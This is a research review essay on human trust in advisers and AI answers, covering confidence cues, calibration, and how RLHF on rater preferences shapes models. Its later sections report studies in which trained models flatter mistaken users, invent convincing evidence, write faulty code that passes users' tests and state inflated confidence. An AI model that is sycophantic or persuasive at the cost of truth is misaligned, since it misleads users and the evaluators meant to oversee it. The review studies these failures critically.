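| Jaquiery and Yeung: adviser right 80% or 59% of the time | 45% | 67% |
| Alysandratos and colleagues: Charlatan's method not explained | 15% | 46% |
| Alysandratos and colleagues: Charlatan's method explained | 28% | 52% |

Feedback increased the share by 22 to 34 percentage points in all four cases. The students who met the Charlatan finished lower mainly because they had started much lower. These figures don't measure how long the improvement lasts, because people made their choices within minutes of seeing the results.

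People can learn something about advisers' accuracy even without feedback. In the first experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people made 500 quick judgments about which of two boxes contained more dots. Two of their four advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. The more accurate advisers had more influence, whether or not participants were told the correct answers. But each group had only 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of feedback.

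Pescetelli and Yeung think people use their own confidence in place of feedback. The surer someone is of her answer, the more heavily she counts disagreement against an adviser. This method fails if the adviser and the listener make the same mistakes, as the Charlatan and the students did.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form opinions of advisers quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. This seems to contradict Leong and Zaki, whose participants gave mistakes too little weight. The difference may be due to the kind of question the advisers answered. Getting a well-known fact wrong shows ignorance, but an adviser who wrongly predicts that a stock will rise may only have been unlucky, so a client who already thinks well of him can easily excuse the mistake.

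### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much harder to fool than scholars have often claimed. He reasons that people who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so humans should have evolved epistemic vigilance, the constant checking that Sperber and colleagues describe. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), a shorter statement of the same case, argues that these checks lead people to reject messages that clash with what they already believe.

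Harkness (2020), in a review of the book, describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the participants who trusted others most were also best at telling whom to trust. Harkness suggests that people learn this skill by trusting others and sometimes finding out that they were wrong. Someone who never relies on an adviser has fewer chances to see how the advice turns out. But being good at judging others could also make people more trusting, since trust is less risky for them.

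People chose the Charlatan because it repeated what they already thought. It persuaded nobody of anything new, so its success does not show that people are gullible in Mercier's sense. They rejected the Expert for contradicting them, as Mercier's account predicts. Despite this vigilance, participants in the student experiments lost about 40% of what they could have earned.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubts Mercier's further claim that deception is therefore rare and rarely persuades people. The results with the Charlatan support this doubt, because a source that tells people what they already believe does not have to overcome their resistance.

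Leong and Zaki's results are harder for Mercier to explain, because their participants put too much trust in an adviser who was guessing, even though he had not flattered their opinions. But they overestimated his accuracy by only 8 percentage points, and they were not fooled by the adviser who was usually wrong.

Much of this disagreement comes from the kind of feedback people received. They chose well when they saw the correct answer immediately, beside the advice, but less well when they had to remember the advice or when an adviser's mistake could have been bad luck. Feedback in real life is often much worse. Leong and Zaki mention Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which 284 political and economic experts made about 28,000 predictions, some about events up to ten years away. The predictions were rarely better than chance, but the media still called the forecasters experts and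 policymakers still listened to them.

A calculation shows how slowly even a careful client would learn. Suppose she wants to know whether an adviser is guessing or is right 75% of the time. If he is in fact guessing, he will make about one mistake for every correct prediction. Each such pair multiplies the odds that he is the good adviser by

(0.75 / 0.5) × (0.25 / 0.5) = 0.75.

A client who starts from even odds would need about 21 predictions before the odds against the adviser reached 20 to 1. That would take three weeks with daily forecasts but two decades with annual ones. Many clients would not check at all. In an experiment by Sah and colleagues, most participants who had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback went without it.

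### What helps people choose

If individuals see too few results to judge an adviser, someone else could collect the results for them. In an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Leong and Zaki recommend publishing numerical records of advisers' past performance. They tested star ratings like those on shopping websites, but not performance records. In their third experiment, 86 people bet on the three advisers and rated them from one to five stars. The average ratings were 3.95 for the best adviser, 2.97 for the guesser and 1.98 for the worst. Another 92 people saw these averages before betting. The second group bet on the guesser 65% of the time, compared with 58% in the first group.

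Leong and Zaki conclude that the ratings passed on and exaggerated the first group's optimism. But the first group's rating of 2.97 is almost exactly the middle of a one-to-five scale, which is fair for someone who is right half the time. The second group's bets suggested that they initially expected him to be right about 63% of the time, so they may have read three stars out of five as 60%. After seeing his results, they rated him 2.68, lower than the first group had. The problem may therefore be the star scale, and a plain record such as "right on 10 of the last 20 predictions" would be harder to misread.

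People can also check a source without waiting for results. Professional fact-checkers tend to leave an unfamiliar website quickly and search for what others say about it, which Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew call lateral reading. They compared 10 fact-checkers with 10 historians and 25 Stanford students, and found that the fact-checkers judged websites faster and more accurately. The historians and students more often stayed on the site and were misled by features such as official-looking logos.

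Schools can teach this habit. In 2022, Wineburg and colleagues reported that 271 students in high-school government classes in one American district improved more at judging online sources after six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading than 228 students in ordinary classes. But students who do better on a classroom test may not keep checking sources at home, where nobody asks them to. Lateral reading also works only if the other sources are better informed than the reader and have not all copied one another, as many of the climate-denial blogs that Harvey and colleagues studied had done.

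## Do the same cues govern trust in AI answers?

People judge AI answers by many of the cues they use to judge human experts. They tend to trust an answer more when it sounds sure or comes with a long explanation, and a friendly style may have a similar effect. These cues often make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones. Wording that expresses doubt makes people more careful, but it helps most when it appears in the answers most likely to be wrong. Current AI systems differ greatly in how well they can identify those answers.

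### The cues in an AI answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are AI systems that produce text. Someone reading a chatbot's written answer can't see a face, hear a voice or check a career history. The model also has nothing personal at stake, unlike a doctor, who may lose her licence for giving dangerous advice. Only the company behind the chatbot can face consequences for its mistakes. Readers therefore have to judge the text itself, by how confident, polished and friendly it sounds, how long it is and whether it cites sources.

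Some of these cues are probably less valid in AI answers than in human writing. Someone who writes three clear paragraphs about a kidney disease has probably studied it, because most people couldn't write them. But a language model can write equally clear paragraphs whether its answer is right or wrong, so the text's processing fluency (how easy it is to read) is little help in judging that particular answer.

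### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' trust in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. This is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and chatbot users do not normally see it. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability of "true".

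The two experiments had 301 participants in total. In the first, 122 people each read a model's ordinary explanations for 40 answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The table shows how well the models' internal confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Model | Type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
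|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, while readers' estimates did so only slightly better than chance. The explanations evidently left out most of the information in the models' internal probabilities. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at spotting wrong answers.

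Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The same level of trust would have been less excessive in ordinary use. All three models are also old, and one is a small version of GPT-4o. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the exact figures no longer apply.

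In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. Readers trusted an answer more when it sounded surer and when its explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

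Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the cases where the two happened to match, such as when an answer with low internal confidence began with "I am not sure". In these cases, readers' trust was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, and no participant used a model whose wording was consistently reliable. People who did might learn to pay even more attention to the wording.

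But matching the wording did not make readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one, and these participants did not know enough to do that. A patient who reads that a chatbot is unsure about a drug, however, can ask a pharmacist.

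### When an answer expresses doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues measured how often people would rely on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on its opening words. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each may come from as few as 25 responses, but the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance.

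Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of doubtful wording in AI answers on 404 people, who could also search the internet. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from an AI search system that was right on four. The system's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to some answers for one group, and impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" for another. The table shows the results, including how willing people were to use the system, on a scale from 1 to 5.

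| Wording | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt added | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Answers that expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure") made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. Answers that expressed it impersonally ("it's not clear") had no significant effect on either. Gaertig and Simmons found a similar difference with human advisers. People thought less of advisers who said they were unsure, but not of those who said an event was uncertain. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot may therefore have a reason to avoid first-person doubt, even though it makes them more accurate.

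Doubt can also lead people to reject right answers. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, participants were right 52.0% of the time when a wrong AI answer expressed doubt and 43.6% when it did not, a gain of 8.4 percentage points. When the AI's answer was right, doubt lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. Adding doubt therefore helps on average if the share of doubtful answers that are wrong is more than

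3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) ≈ 26%.

The same calculation gives about 43% for the impersonal wording. These thresholds are rough, but they show why a model shouldn't hedge every answer. If it is right 95% of the time, doing so will mislead people more often than it helps them.

The group without AI did best, but only because the AI was so often wrong. When it was right, people with access to its ordinary answers were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% of those without it. When it was wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. If people relied on the AI to the same extent whatever its accuracy, access would help once it was right more than

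31.7 / (31.7 + 10.6) ≈ 75%

of the time. The same habit of accepting AI answers can thus be harmful with one model and useful with a better one.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

AI answers usually come with explanations, and sometimes with links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how each affects trust. They gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation and whether it included three links. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

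| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones unless the answers came with sources. This was partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

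Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked usually got the question wrong too, but they were right more often (37.0% of the time) than those who could have clicked but did not (24.2%). Some of this difference may be because more careful people click more.

The benefit also depended on the linked sources being real, relevant and mostly accurate, because such sources often contradicted a wrong answer. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues described earlier, references made false claims more persuasive to people who trusted science. Some of Theta's users likewise said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. A chatbot that cites irrelevant pages could therefore gain the trust of users who do not open them.

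Contradictions put some people off, but people usually accepted an answer even when its own explanation contradicted it. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only half. People accepted the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and the consistent ones 83.3%. These explanations belonged to different questions, so the contradictions may not account for the whole difference.

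*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates saw eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were right. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

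| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

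The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They conclude that ordinary explanations increase it, but it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. An argument for the answer made people slightly more likely to accept wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right ones by more. The same was true of explanations in the experiment with Theta, though in both studies the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

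Explanations that gave arguments for and against had the best result, and they resemble the two-sided messages that make human sources seem more trustworthy. But for wrong answers, their advantage over no explanation was 7 points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be chance.

A clearer finding is that in 83% of cases participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning text. A different model had written the argument after seeing the answer, so the argument could not have described how the first model worked. Participants seem to have treated a satisfying argument for the answer as an explanation of how the AI reached it.

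### Friendliness and the decision to check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) examines when people check a chatbot's answers on the web. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three. They could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Half the participants had a chatbot with a neutral style, and the others had one that added emojis, called each question "amazing" and offered to help further.

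Participants differed sharply in how much they checked. Of those who took part, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened any. Neither the chatbot's accuracy nor its style made a difference to how much people checked. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check. Checking therefore seems to have depended more on the person than on the answer.

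Friendliness roughly doubled the estimated odds that participants agreed with the chatbot, both when it was wrong (*p* = 0.030) and when it was right, though the second effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The researchers present the first result as a hidden danger of warmth, but friendliness may simply have made people more likely to agree in general. Even that effect was not significant across all answers (*p* = 0.077). The neutral chatbot also scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, so the study compared a fairly warm chatbot with a very warm one.

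Those who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, while those who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages did not. This is a correlation, and the researchers had chosen questions for which search results were misleading. Agreement between two chatbots may also be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts, because different models learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes.

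A chatbot can also gain trust by seeming to listen. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The chatbot first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions, for example by suggesting an installation date that was too late.

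People who answered the chatbot's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time examining the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. Their general trust in the chatbot did not change, so a survey about trust would not have detected the effect. Some extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations reflected their preferences. But the questions covered only preferences, so they gave no reason to think that the chatbot had checked the other requirements.

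*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of over-trust in what people do on screen. The researchers recorded the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted, plausible errors. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit text after pasting it. Those who let many through tended to skip the instructions, copy whole passages and return to the chatbot repeatedly.

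Some of the people who over-trusted the chatbot doubted a false statement enough to ask a follow-up question about it, but then accepted it anyway. Asking the chatbot about its own statement is the opposite of lateral reading, in which fact-checkers leave a website to find out what others say about it.

### Does a model's stated confidence track its accuracy?

Readers may be right to trust a model's confident answer if its confident answers are usually correct. Researchers test this by prompting models for a numerical confidence rating. The results vary greatly between models, even among recent ones.

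*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to say who wrote a text, a very hard task, and how sure they were. The table shows four of the models. Confident mistakes are the share of all answers that gave a wrong name with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
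| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident, and only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, respectively, were confident mistakes. A reader who took stated confidence at face value would trust these two models slightly too little and DeepSeek's far too much.

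A model's stated confidence can be less useful on other tasks. In a test reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, which implies about two mistakes, but about 21 were wrong. Nearly all its answers fell in this top range, so its stated confidence could hardly help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more.

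Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.103, where lower is better) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst (0.367). Two models beat the human tester, but one person is a weak standard for comparison.

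A model can express appropriate confidence and still abandon a right answer when challenged. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, generally stated more confidence when it was right than when it was wrong, but it was extremely prone to changing its answer when researchers contradicted it. Users who test an answer by objecting to it may therefore learn little from whether the model changes it.

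A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 models that anyone can download. Across questions, the correlation between stated and internal confidence averaged only 0.135. The typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 29 percentage points in models given extra training to follow instructions and 19 points in models without it.

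*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports one reason for the overconfidence. The researchers showed six downloadable models a question with an answer, presented as either the model's own or the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own, depending on the measure. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident it was therefore brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. The models in both studies are weaker than the leading ones, so the problem may be larger or smaller in the chatbots most people use.

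All these tests also asked the model to rate its confidence as a number, which chatbot users seldom do. Users usually see only the wording of the answer, and a model that gives accurate ratings on request may still write every answer in the same assured tone.

### When people trust AI too little

People also reject correct AI answers. In the experiment with Theta, when a correct answer came without an explanation or sources, about a third of participants' responses went against it. Some participants said a one-sentence answer felt incomplete. Their doubt is understandable, but it made them less accurate, because the answer was just as correct without the explanation.

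Yazan and colleagues found that people often rejected the chatbot's right answers when they thought a question was too hard for it, though the same suspicion protected them when the chatbot was wrong. Trust in chatbots made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Neither attitude helped people tell which answers to accept, so a campaign that only made everyone more sceptical would lead them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

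Labelling an answer as AI-written could increase or reduce trust, depending on what readers think of AI. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes a study by Klingbeil and colleagues in which knowing that advice came from AI was enough to make people rely on it too much. But a label should reduce trust among people who expect chatbots to be wrong, and the participants who trusted chatbots least were less likely to accept their correct answers. The same article describes an experiment by Shekar and colleagues in which people, even medical experts, tended to prefer AI answers to medical questions over doctors' answers when they did not know who had written them.

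### How AI differs from a human adviser

Developers can read a probability for an answer from a language model, which nobody can do with a doctor's brain. They could therefore make the model's wording reflect that probability, as in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. This would work only if the probability is a good guide to accuracy, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the training that turns a model into a chatbot makes the probability a worse guide.

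A human adviser who exaggerates her confidence risks her reputation, and listeners can take that into account. A model has no reputation of its own to protect, but some people still attribute such motives to it. When Kim and colleagues asked 186 participants why the AI had expressed doubt, most (102) took it as a sign of ignorance, as they might with a person, saying that the AI could not answer the question or had found conflicting information. A few thought it was protecting its credibility, avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful.

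Chatbots are also much easier to test than most human advisers. A client may need decades to judge someone who makes one forecast a year, but she can ask a chatbot a hundred questions with known answers in an afternoon. But the results apply only to similar questions and to that version of the model. Companies often release new versions within months, and newer models are not always better calibrated, so a user who has learned how far to trust one may have to test the next one too.

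## What do these habits predict when people's ratings train AI?

When developers train a language model on people's ratings, the model should produce more of whatever raters reward, whether or not it is linked to accuracy. There is good evidence that raters can miss errors in assertive answers, tend to reject expressions of doubt and sometimes prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user. The evidence that training on such ratings makes answers more misleading is weaker, because the best-known experiment had serious flaws.

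### How ratings train a model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. First, people judge answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, users ask a question, read answers from two models and say which is better. Second, developers train a scoring model to predict these judgments, because asking a person about every new answer would cost too much. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

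Raters are laypeople for many of the answers they judge, so they probably rely on the same cues as other laypeople. If they reward a cue more than its validity justifies, training will add the cue to wrong answers as well as right ones, and its validity will fall. In the earlier example, confidence lost its value in the same way when non-experts took a public speaking course.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this should happen. In an idealised version of the method, training changes the probability of each possible answer so that

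new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × score),

where *β* is how strongly training favours high scores. If *β* is small, a trait becomes more common when answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. If *β* is large, a few answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average. Training can't amplify a trait that the model never shows. In the researchers' computer experiments, higher scores for agreement with users' false beliefs were common, and they predicted which way a model's behaviour shifted.

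Suppose that a model starts with the figures from the public-speaking example: half of its answers are right, and it sounds confident in 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Suppose also that the scoring model rewards only confidence, and that training multiplies the odds of confident wording by six. The odds rise from 4:1 to 24:1 for right answers and from 2:3 to 4:1 for wrong ones, so the model now sounds confident in 96% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The chance that a confident answer is right falls from 0.67 to

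0.96 / (0.96 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55.

Hesitant wording would still be a useful warning, but it would appear in only 12% of answers, down from 40%. In practice, raters also reward accuracy when they can recognise it, so training could make a model more accurate while making its confidence less informative.

### Assertive and hesitant answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive style hides errors from raters. The researchers told several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers looked for seven kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers found a factual error, excluding refusals.

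| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught more than half of the factual errors in cautious answers but less than a tenth of those in assertive ones. The researchers' figures are rough because each comes from at most about 60 answers, and the researchers may have been especially alert to errors they expected. But the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is large for assertive answers.

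The crowdworkers could have checked more. They had instructions to use Google or Wikipedia, but they earned only 60 pence for each pair of answers they examined. Raters may therefore leave an answer unchecked even when they could check it.

Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, because good answers may also seem more assertive. In a separate set of answers, a factual error lowered the quality rating much less than a refusal did.

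Raters don't seem to prefer emphatic certainty, however. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined existing collections of human comparisons and found expressions of doubt in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and expressions of strong certainty in 2.72% of preferred texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. Raters liked plain statements best, which fits Teigen and Juanchich's finding that people often trust a statement less when the speaker calls it certain. These differences are small, and raters may be partly justified in disliking doubt, since doubtful answers are probably wrong more often.

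A preference for plain statements can still mislead. In the trivia task, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. A model that never mentions doubt will therefore seem sure of everything. When a scoring model trained on such comparisons rated the openings of answers, plain ones averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. The researchers gave it only the openings, such as "I think it's", so the scores could not reflect whether an answer was right.

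### Answers that agree with the user

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated its origin by analyzing 15,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers, collected by the AI company Anthropic. They described each pair by 23 features and tested which ones predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

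In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers choose between two replies to a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers had picked each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary flattery would probably fool fewer people. But the crowdworkers did not necessarily share the misconceptions, and people who did might have been easier to persuade.

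More recent work suggests that raters favour agreement mainly when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analysed three collections of human comparisons of AI answers, including Anthropic's. They used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the alternative did, minus how often it agreed less.

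| Collection | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users judging answers to their own questions | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | People from five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, because raters should prefer answers that agree with valid claims. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid claims about morals or relationships, perhaps because the answers supported their own opinions. People in the abortion experiment likewise favoured experts who agreed with them. But the collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so we can't isolate the effect of who is rating by comparing them.

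Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding a model even for justified agreement could teach it to associate agreement in general with reward. Inappropriate agreement also has sources other than ratings. Across 14 models, putting a description of the user just before a question increased it by about 7 percentage points, without any further training.

### Does training make answers more misleading?

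Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing people's judgments of a model's answers before and after the model's training. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the model's answer and its argument, and earned twice as much for a correct decision. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers.

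| Task and source of the training score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, scores based on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, scores based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, scores based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's approval of all answers, right and wrong, rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were right barely changed. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the students' tests more often. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

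But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading task. The scoring model was never given the passages, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The language model was given passages, but about 87% of them had been cut too short to contain the answer, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly but could still learn to sound correct.

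The critics, Chandna and colleagues, reran the training based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it didn't fall as scores rose, which had happened in the original set-up. The missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but perhaps not the whole original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two set-ups, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

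Their results fit the prediction better than they may seem to. A scoring model can reward accuracy only if it can see the passage; otherwise it has to reward how an argument sounds. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often. But developers would normally give both models the text they need, so the original figures probably exaggerate how much ordinary training misleads people.

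*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that ratings rose while answers got worse. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The evaluators may not have liked the misleading language itself, since training could have improved the answers in other ways.

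### Training models to be warm

If raters reward friendliness, training could affect accuracy as well as tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on real conversations in which they had rewritten the chatbot's replies in a way meant to make them warmer without changing their content. The warm models' error rates averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness.

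The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. These cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' mistakes. Warm replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in errors. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

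A friendly style could therefore become a sign of lower accuracy, even though people in Yazan and colleagues' study were, if anything, more likely to agree with a friendly chatbot. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on examples, not on people's ratings. They suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness but did not test this. Their five models are also no longer among the best available, and companies may use more sophisticated training that keeps a warm model accurate.

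### Better raters and better use of ratings

Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate. This should help, but readers in the study by Wen and colleagues still approved many wrong answers under a three-minute limit, even though they had practised the task and earned more for correct decisions. The people who had established the right answers had no time limit, so time may matter as much as skill. Experts are expensive, and they are laypeople outside their own fields. Combining several raters' votes removes some individual mistakes, but not those most raters share.

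AI could help raters by breaking a task into smaller parts, writing tests, criticising an answer or arguing both sides in a debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) studied debate with human judges who did not have the whole story being debated, so its results are encouraging for answers that raters cannot fully check. However, Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

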